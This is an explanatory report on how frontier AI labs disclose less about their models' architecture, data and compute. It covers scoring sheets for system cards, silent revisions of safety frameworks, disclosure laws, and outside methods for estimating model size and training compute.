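The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta tightened its rules later in 2025, requiring its long-standing research lab, FAIR, to put its work through an additional review before publishing it. Meta had been pushing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time on sharing research. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, was so bothered that he talked to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist. According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers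 from publishing, but that denial doesn't rule out more review and longer delays.

The complaints at OpenAI mostly concern research on AI's effects on society. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, left in October 2024 and said the constraints on publishing had "become too much" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*). In December 2025 another departing researcher accused the company of silencing research. OpenAI defended its economic research team, saying the team's work covers both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*).

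Anonymous sources in a spring 2026 New York Times article said that Chris Lehane, who joined OpenAI as a lobbyist, had killed or sidelined five research projects, according to Saunders's summary in *AI Politics 13*. The projects covered AI's environmental impact, the gender gap among ChatGPT users, the gap between urban and rural use, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasting. Lehane told the newspaper that he wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Saunders reads this as confirming that OpenAI gave some research lower priority, though Lehane presented it as a preference about method.

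Saunders contrasts this with Anthropic, which has published unflattering findings about its own product. In one experiment, junior engineers who used Claude Code didn't finish their tasks much faster and understood the work less well. He adds that Anthropic is also selective about what it publishes, and that the results of an internal survey became public only through a leak.

Most of this evidence comes from anonymous employees or from people who had fallen out with their employer, and none of the labs has published a list of the papers it rejected. But the accounts from three companies are consistent, and DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. Internal review now probably stops or delays some research that these labs would have published a few years earlier, though how much is unknown.

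### Why totals mislead

A lab can publish more papers while revealing less about its models. If it cuts its papers on building models from 50 a year to 10 and raises its safety papers from 20 to 70, its total rises from 70 to 80, but someone trying to rebuild its models loses most of the relevant papers. A safety researcher may still be better off, because a detailed paper on how to test or monitor a model can be more useful to them than a description of its architecture.

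Safety papers make up a substantial part of the generative AI papers that the big companies publish. Strauss and colleagues classified 383 of the 2,157 generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (18%) as safety and reliability research, compared with 795 of 6,104 (13%) from the six universities. These counts do not divide credit among authors.

However, the companies' safety papers increasingly concentrate on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. Outsiders would struggle to do this research themselves, because only the companies have records of how people use their products.

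The total also depends on what counts as safety research. Strauss and colleagues include work on problems that arise after release, such as bias. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers only technical work that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and only at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. If a lab moved its researchers from bias to alignment, its safety count would rise under the narrow definition and stay the same under the broad one.

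Since 2026, AI-generated papers have been able to outnumber all others in a publication count. In October, Fields Medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin criticised OpenAI's mass release of AI-generated proofs. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) puts the release at 700 papers, about eleven times the 64 that Strauss and colleagues attributed to OpenAI from January 2020 to March 2025. A database that counted them all would make OpenAI appear far more open in 2026, but mathematicians can check every line of a proof without learning anything about the model's size, data or training.

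## Scoring technical reports and system cards

The sheet below is for checking whether labs still explain how they build their models. It lists twelve facts to look for in their technical reports and system cards, each worth one point.

| Item | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Enough numbers (layers, width and so on) to write the model's code |
| Size | The parameter count |
| Data sources | The main sources by name, and the share of each |
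| Data quantity | The number of tokens used in training |
| Compute | Total FLOP, or enough about the chips and hours to calculate it |
| Training stages | Every stage, and what the model learns from in each |
| Ablations | What happened when the developer changed one choice |
| Evaluation prompts | The wording used in the headline tests |
| Test-set overlap | How much test material was in the training data, and how the developer checked |
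| Risk tests | Results of tests for harmful behaviour, and whether safeguards were on |
| Outside testers | Who tested the model, and for what |
| Known failures | Specific things the model still gets wrong |

If a document refers readers elsewhere, the scorer should follow the reference. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* has entries for architecture and training data, but both only refer to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

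The condition about safeguards comes from an argument in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues. Testing a model without safeguards measures the harm it could do if someone got around them, while testing it with safeguards measures whether they work. Most companies report only one of the two. When Bowen and colleagues looked at both for GPT-4o, they found high levels of both dangerous capabilities and compliance with harmful requests.

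### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper earns 11 of the 12 points. A table in the paper gives the number of layers and the width of eight models. The largest has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The paper lists five datasets and their shares of the training mix, from 60% for filtered web pages to 3% for Wikipedia. The point for datasets is a little generous, because OpenAI identified two of them, both book collections, only as "Books1" and "Books2".

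OpenAI put the training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Readers can check this, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the GPT-3 paper, lists the prompts for each task in an appendix. OpenAI also searched the training data for passages that matched test questions, and rescored the model on the questions without matches. It admitted that a bug had left some known overlaps in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. The risk tests covered bias and whether people could tell the model's news articles from real ones. The paper loses one point because it reports no testing by outsiders.

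The 2023 GPT-4 report scores seven points, none of them for the first five items. OpenAI described GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model trained on public and licensed data, and said it was withholding further details because of competition and safety.

The GPT-4 technical report named the two main training stages, compared exam results before and after training on human feedback, and printed example exam prompts. OpenAI also checked the tests for overlap with the training data, and dropped BIG-bench, a large benchmark, from the results after finding parts of it there. More than 50 outside experts tested the model, so the report earns the point for outside testing that GPT-3 missed. Afridi and colleagues credit the report with setting a precedent by presenting benchmark results, safety disclosures and limitations together.

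So in three years OpenAI's flagship document lost every point for what the model was made of and gained one for testing.

### The 2025 flagships

The Transparency Index has indicators close to ten of the twelve items, so its results can extend the comparison to three companies' 2025 models. The first two columns below each score a single document. The other three use Wan and colleagues' published results, which cover everything a company had made public. A dash marks an item left out of the comparison.

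| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Size | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Data sources | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Data quantity | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Compute | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Training stages | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| Ablations | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Evaluation prompts | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
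| Test-set overlap | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Risk tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside testers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known failures | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Total | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 9 |

A few of these cells are inferences. Anthropic earned three points in the upstream domain, all for how it acquires data, so it earned none for training stages. Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI scored on only two indicators where Anthropic didn't, and neither concerns training, so OpenAI can't have earned a point for training stages either.

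The totals make the decline since 2023 look steeper than it was, because the index is stricter on some items. For example, it requires code as well as prompts, a requirement that the GPT-3 paper would probably fail too. A "No" can also cover a partial disclosure. Google has said that Gemini 2.5 is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, but this isn't enough to rebuild it. The first five rows are more reliable because the difference there is between exact figures and no figures.

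### Why the documents get longer

The GPT-3 paper is about 75 pages long and the GPT-4 report about 100. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, yet the deeplearning.ai article *Behold Mythos!* lists the models' parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

The extra pages are mostly about testing. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the section on model training starts on page 8 and ends by page 9. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks take up twelve pages, harmful manipulation takes up fifteen, and the chapter on loss of control runs from page 63 to at least page 92. Each of the three misuse areas the report covers has its own section on independent external testing.

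Facts about how a model was built take up little space. The five that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4 would fit on one page, so a lab can remove them without making a document noticeably shorter. Risk testing takes up more space as models improve, because more capable models need tests in more areas. Companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and they need somewhere to report the tests those frameworks require.

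Companies also have more reason to withhold details about data and compute than good safety results, which don't help a competitor build anything. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may see their spending on compute as a competitive advantage.

The added material can be useful to safety researchers, and it includes disclosures about testing of a kind the GPT-3 paper didn't have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log identifying which of its alignment tests OpenAI built after training. OpenAI also warns in the card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credits an outside group, CAIS, for contributing to one of the tests.

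It is harder to judge whether the tests support the company's conclusions. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes that a reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to the safety claim, then to the safeguard, and then to the remaining risk. If one of these links is missing, the reader has only a summary of the company's judgement. A twelve-point sheet can't show that a link is missing, since it only records that the test results are there.

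### Late and missing documents

To catch missing documents as well as late ones, a researcher should start from a list of models and record when each one's first safety document appeared.

| Model | Public release | First safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Short model card, no technical report | – |
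| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No technical safety report | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Model card at release | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Model card and safety report at release | None |

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. On 2 April 2025 it told Fortune (2025) that a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not published it. Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release experimental, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google published the report, a model card, on the day it released a preview version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model as the experimental one. The card did not mention outside testing until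 Google updated it on 28 April.

Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments, and that a more detailed technical report would follow with the final version. The public could use the experimental version for three weeks before any safety document existed. This delay probably explains Google's "No" for risk tests in the table above, since Wan and colleagues count only results that a company publishes at release. Google's later technical report did include tests for dangerous capabilities.

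OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", as Fortune also reported. That rule lets the company decide which of its models need a report. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta published no technical report to supply the missing details.

Google has been more punctual since. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that it released Gemini 3's model card and safety results along with the model, but he was disappointed that it didn't name the outside testers. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next flagship on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". A second post by Kavukcuoglu announced the general release on 13 October, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for the card. The delay is zero counting from the release, or up to 13 days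 counting from the announcement, so it is best to record both dates.

### Can outsiders rerun the tests?

Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index reported capability test scores for their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Only IBM did so for risk tests, and no company did so for tests of safeguards.

Small details in how a test is run can change the score a lot. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem. With one attempt per problem, it will score about 60%. If the developer allows three independent attempts and counts a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. An outsider who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell which method produced a score, or compare it with a competitor's.

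No company adequately disclosed its train-test overlap, the share of test material that was also in the training data. A model can memorise the answers to questions it saw in training, which inflates its score. If a model would normally get half of a test's 1,000 questions right, but 200 of them leaked into its training data and it memorised those answers, it will score 60%. Outsiders can't calculate the overlap without the training data, but the developer can calculate and publish it, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 and GPT-4. This is one of the few disclosures lost since then that would give competitors almost no help.

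Labs have better reasons to keep some risk tests private. Detailed questions about making a biological weapon could help someone make one, and published questions tend to end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's safety results compares the model with its predecessor partly on difficult requests from real use, which would be hard to publish without exposing users. A company could still let a few outsiders rerun such tests under confidentiality, and could publish the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the exact model version.

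### Silent changes to safety frameworks

A published commitment is useful to outsiders only if they can tell when the company changes it. To measure how often they could, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each developer's own account of its changes.

Seven of the developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments between them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

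Eight of the pairs came with an account. (The other four were all from xAI, which published none.) These eight contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly announced 140 of them and did not mention 118. In the remaining 134 cases they mentioned the commitment, or the general type of commitment, without explaining what had changed. Zhu calculates two rates of silent revision, depending on how these partial announcements count:

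$$\text{strict} = \frac{118 + 134}{392} = 64\% \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{118}{392} = 30\%$$

The lenient rate is the better estimate of how often readers get no warning, because the strict rate also includes cases where a careful reader would at least know which part of the framework to check.

One version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of AI research "from 2020–2024 rates". The next version replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates", which removed both the 2x figure and the 2020–2024 baseline. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI's first framework committed the company to continue enabling external research and government access. The second version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned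 this change.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and when these are counted, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent and suggests that changelog writers may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

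Longer explanations were not much better than short ones. Listing more individual changes seemed to help, though eight pairs are too few to be confident. The only complete method was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for most of its recent revisions, but not for the largest one that Zhu traced, which had 86 material changes. Anthropic's account did not mention 27 of them.

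The main weakness is that Zhu designed the codebook and settled disputed cases, and the other coders were all Claude models. Two of those models agreed fairly poorly with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. On the 50 commitments they recoded, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the overall strict rate to 49%. So the exact figure of 64% depends on judgement calls, but readers probably couldn't fully learn about at least half of the changes.

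### Why to archive every version

Zhu also found nine cases in which a company had replaced a framework with different text under the same web address or version label. Two of the replacements were material. A citation to "version 2" may therefore refer to either of two texts. Zhu could not retrieve three known versions. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier texts of a separate compliance framework, so readers can see the framework's changelog but can't check it against those texts.

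System cards also change after publication, sometimes within a day. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it on 8 April. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company removed a quotation that had actually come from Claude Opus 4.6 and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card after two days, and OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card after six. Both companies deserve credit for listing their changes, but they choose which ones to list.

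Researchers should save each file on the day it appears, with its web address, its date and a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does. Any score should name the version it applies to. Otherwise an auditor who checks a company against its current framework will treat unannounced changes as part of the original.

### What the law requires, and who sees it

The EU's AI Act now gives regulators access to some of the facts missing from system cards. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and show it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The documentation covers the architecture, parameter count, training data and training compute, which is nearly everything in the first five rows of the scoring sheet. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

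| Law | In public | To regulators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents for the most capable models |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of safety documents where needed | Safety framework and its updates; a safety report on each of the most capable models |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents; summaries of risks from models in internal use |
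| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Safety incidents |

The EU duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to start in August 2026. Models already on the market must comply by August 2027. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and send the AI Office any update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed.

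Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is an example of the public part. It covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and lists its last update as 2 July 2026, about seven months after the model's release, though it is still labelled version 1. Google states in it that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of an earlier model. Google earned no point for that kind of information in the 2025 index, when its flagship was Gemini 2.5.

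California's two laws took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, the new version and a justification. They may redact trade secrets and security details. AB 2013 covers many more developers because it applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians. It requires a high-level description of the training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, but a developer can comply without publishing enough detail to rebuild the dataset.

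New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It is similar to SB 53 but requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies did not yet have to follow it in early December 2026.

Zhu argues that the EU Code and SB 53 set the wrong requirement for framework changes, because a company can explain in general terms why it revised a document without listing the commitments it weakened. By the strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in the three pairs of versions completed before SB 53 took effect, compared with 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight pairs are too few to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign yet that it has made revisions easier to follow. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. The AI Office could already check such lists for the companies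 that signed the Code.

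## Recording what is withheld about architecture and training

The EU's AI Office can ask a developer for its model's size, training data and compute. Everyone else depends on what companies publish and what outsiders can estimate, and a good public record distinguishes between the two. For each model, it lists six facts: parameter count, data size, training compute, training time, hardware and training code. It marks each fact as stated by the developer, estimated by someone else, or unknown, and gives a source and a date. Estimates also need a method and a range, because some are little better than guesses.

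Whoever keeps the record should add new entries without overwriting old ones, because companies sometimes stop disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for instance, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2024, but Wan and colleagues found that it did not disclose its compute in 2025.

### What developers still state

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly figures on whether developers released the training code for notable models, using a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. By 2023, most had unreleased code. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 models (84%) and made it open source for four.

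Parameter counts are easier to find. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) examined 418 models released between January 2018 and February 2025 and found that developers omit the parameter count for roughly two-fifths of new models. Disclosure of size, hardware and training time peaked in 2020, when a few flagship releases were unusually well documented. The sample mildly favours well-documented models and includes more than a hundred small developers, so frontier labs probably omit parameter counts much more often.

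The 2025 Transparency Index shows how much disclosure varies between companies. Its four indicators for model information cover a model's basic properties (such as size), its detailed architecture, any models it derives from, and the compute needed to run it. The table gives the share of indicators each company earned.

| Company | Model information | Compute | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
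| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 44% | 20% |
| Meta | 75% | 22% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 75% | 11% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 38% | 26% | 15% |

The average for compute overstates what most companies disclosed, because IBM and Writer earned every point and the other 11 companies averaged 12%. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run took. Google earned its one point for naming its compute provider. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for data properties, meaning they disclosed neither the size of the dataset nor its mix of languages and subjects.

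### Estimating training compute

If a developer states the parameter count and the number of training tokens, anyone can estimate the training compute as six operations per parameter per token, the formula that confirmed OpenAI's figure for GPT-3. About two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and the other four calculate how to adjust the weights. Epoch AI prefers this kind of count whenever there is enough information for it, according to *Estimation*, its guide to the methods behind its database.

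GPT-3 is an easy case because OpenAI stated both inputs, which give 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose it had stated neither, and an outsider could guess each only to within a factor of three. If both guesses were wrong in the same direction, the estimate could be off by a factor of nine, so the true figure could lie between 3.5 × 10²² and 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel. Treating each factor of three as a 90% range, the product's 90% range would then be a factor of about 4.7 (3 to the power of √2) either way, or 6.7 × 10²² to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider still couldn't be sure that GPT-3 had passed 10²³ FLOP, the level at which Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale". The errors may also not be independent, for example if both guesses come from the same rumour.

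For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that each token uses go into the formula. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, putting in the total would overstate the compute 20-fold.

Researchers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, as Vaswani and colleagues did for the transformer. Epoch AI multiplies the chip time by the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved in training. Training OpenAI's image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI gets 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50%, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. That error is tolerable, but the method is this accurate only if the company discloses which chips it used and for how long.

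When a company reveals none of this, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 90% of the errors fell between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method overestimates compute for developers that have learned to use it more efficiently. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, because they do extra computation while answering.

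Epoch AI's list of 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which runs to mid-2025, shows how little outsiders know about the leading labs. Epoch AI marked nine of its estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no estimate. The figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is speculative. Epoch AI based it on its estimate for an earlier, smaller Claude model, and thought the true value was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. That range includes 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53, so it doesn't settle whether the model is above the threshold.

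These gaps already existed in April 2024, when *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 models that had passed 10²³ FLOP of training compute and another 86, including Claude 3, that might have but lacked confirmed training details.

Anyone who copies a number from Epoch AI's database should also copy its confidence label. "Confident" means the 90% range extends a factor of three above and below the estimate. The factor is ten for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative", so the top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

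### Estimating a model's size

A larger model needs more chip time for each token, so it tends to be slower and more expensive to use. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) uses this to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4, and served it at 100–150 tokens per second. GPT-4 Turbo, which came between the two, ran at 55 at most. Erdil modelled the cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on chips at $3 an hour, allowed for a profit margin, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters.

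Erdil warns that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It also starts from a figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. OpenAI withheld the model's size from its technical report, so any error in that figure would carry over. A company can also change its prices for reasons unrelated to the model.

A newer method estimates a model's size from its answers to factual questions instead of from prices. Nobody can deduce the year an obscure museum opened, so a model that gives the right year has probably stored it in its weights, which have limited room. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, some about little-known computer scientists, and put them to 93 open-weight models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used this relationship to estimate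 the sizes of closed models from their scores.

Li's estimates have a 90% range that extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The estimate for GPT-5.5, for example, is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the models used for calibration are larger than about 1 trillion, so estimates above that size are even less certain. Grok 4 allows a partial check. According to Stanford HAI, an open model with 32 billion parameters is nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4, which implies just under 3 trillion for Grok 4. That is within the range of Li's estimate, which is 2 trillion with a range from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion.

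Refusals are a bigger problem because the score rises so slowly with size that a model declining 5% more of the questions, all of which it could have answered, will look about half as large. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals and treats the figures for such models as lower bounds. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* estimates that Opus 4.8 uses 650 billion parameters per token, nearly three times Li's estimate of the total. Li's calibration also excludes open models that refused excessively, so the stated range is probably too narrow for closed models that refuse often.

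*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead tests how well models have memorised popular texts. This method also gives lower bounds on model size, and it can rank two models by size. Nikolić found signs that some developers' models have grown a lot between generations, while other developers' models seem to stay below a certain size.

Researchers once recovered the internal width of a production model from its API outputs, and providers then restricted those outputs. A company can therefore affect how much outsiders can add to the record by changing what its API returns, even if it never changes its documents.

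### Missing models and a changing mix

Stanford HAI reports that parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. It adds that this probably understates the growth, because the frontier labs no longer report theirs. The trend therefore mainly reflects developers who still publish model sizes.

Closed models may have followed a very different path. Erdil's estimates imply that the leading ones shrank nearly tenfold between GPT-4 and late 2024, and Li's imply that the largest had grown to several trillion parameters by 2026. A chart of reported sizes would miss both changes. But the estimates don't agree well enough to replace the missing data. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's questions and GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which would make GPT-4o about three-fifths of GPT-4's size, while Erdil's estimates make it about an eighth.

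Stanford HAI relies more on training compute, which it says has kept rising and which outsiders can estimate without the developer's help. This is the better series, and a tenfold rise would be hard to miss even if the estimates were off by a factor of two or three. The estimates are much less reliable for comparing labs. Stanford HAI says it can't fully substantiate recent comparisons between American and Chinese models because the American developers have not reported their compute.

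A different weakness of the training-code series is that the kind of model in the database changes. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, matters historically or has many users. It also flags models that cost more than $1 million to develop. A paper from 2025 has had little time to collect 1,000 citations, so recent entries probably lean towards commercial products. Epoch AI notes in its projections of model counts that models trained with far less compute than the largest are also less likely to qualify.

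A change in the mix of developers can change the overall disclosure rate even if no developer becomes more secretive. Suppose universities always release the training code for 80% of their models and companies for 20%. If each group makes half of the notable models, 50% will come with code. If the companies' share rises to 90%, only 26% will.

Something like this has probably contributed to the decline, since companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and universities alone made one. But it can't explain the 2025 level, because even if the other eight models all lacked training code, so did at least 72 of the 87 company models (83%). To find out how much companies have changed, someone would need to calculate the same percentage for company models in 2020 or follow a fixed group of labs.

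OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95 models, so a decision at one of these companies can shift the whole series. Researchers should save a dated copy of the database because Epoch AI keeps adding old models. Stanford HAI used a copy from 12 February 2026 and warns that its yearly totals might not match those in its previous report.

### Closed labs and open developers

The record differs greatly between a closed model, an open-weight model and one whose developer disclosed almost everything. The entries below combine Wan and colleagues' findings with estimates from Li and Epoch AI.

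| Fact | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | IBM Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Estimated: 0.65–6.7 trillion | Stated | Stated |
| Data size | Unknown | Stated | Stated |
| Training compute | Estimated: above 10²⁵ FLOP | Not stated, but possible to calculate | Stated |
| Training time | Unknown | Stated | Stated |
| Hardware | Unknown | Stated | Stated |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld | Released |

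Some of DeepSeek's entries follow almost automatically from its release of model weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and see how the layers fit together, so a company that releases them can hardly keep the model's size or architecture secret. All five open-weight developers in the 2025 index earned at least three of the four points for model information. Of the eight closed developers, only Writer earned that many, and Anthropic was the only other one to earn any.

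Training data and compute are a better test of openness, because the weights don't reveal them. DeepSeek disclosed more about compute and data properties than every closed developer except Writer. It published the hardware and training time, from which outsiders can estimate the compute if they assume a utilisation rate. But it gave only the size of its dataset, not the mix of languages or subjects. Alibaba and Meta also gave only the size of their datasets, and they disclosed less about compute than DeepSeek did.

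Ai2, a non-profit research institute, goes further and publishes the data and training code for its OLMo models. The Transparency Index covers only companies, so Ai2 has no score. Islam and Zaman found no compute figure for OLMo 3, but this gap matters much less than the one for o3, because readers can apply the formula to OLMo 3's parameter count and data.

In September 2026, Epoch AI tried to infer how the architectures of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models handle long prompts by timing how long the models took to start answering. In a standard transformer, every token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI sent 262 requests to four models, with prompts of up to 900,000 tokens. Its fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Terra implies that 10,000 extra tokens add 0.07 seconds to the wait for a 100,000-token prompt and 0.22 seconds for a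 million-token prompt. For Claude Sonnet 5, the estimate is 0.13 seconds at both lengths.

Epoch AI infers that Anthropic's models depend much less on full attention, though the results for Claude Opus 5 were too noisy to be conclusive. It could not determine which alternative Anthropic uses, or in how many layers. This information is public for the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, which have three layers of a less compute-intensive kind of attention for every layer of full attention.

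None of the methods described here reveals how a closed lab filtered its data, and that information may be more useful to another developer than the parameter count. Stanford HAI reports that Ai2's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks, and attributes this to the pruning, deduplication and curation of the OLMo model's training data.

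## Tracking who can use the models and how

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model by using it, even if they don't know its size, training data or architecture. How much they learn depends on the kind of access they have. A company can change that access without publishing a paper or a new system card, so access needs to be recorded separately from publications.

### A ladder of access

The ladder below runs from the least access to the most.

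| Rung | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing | Claude Mythos Preview before April 2026 |
| Selected partners | Use the model if the company picks them | Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 |
| Chat product | Type in questions and read the answers | The model behind ChatGPT in its first three months |
| API | Send thousands of prompts automatically | Claude Fable 5 |
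| API with token probabilities | See how probable each possible next token was | GPT-4o |
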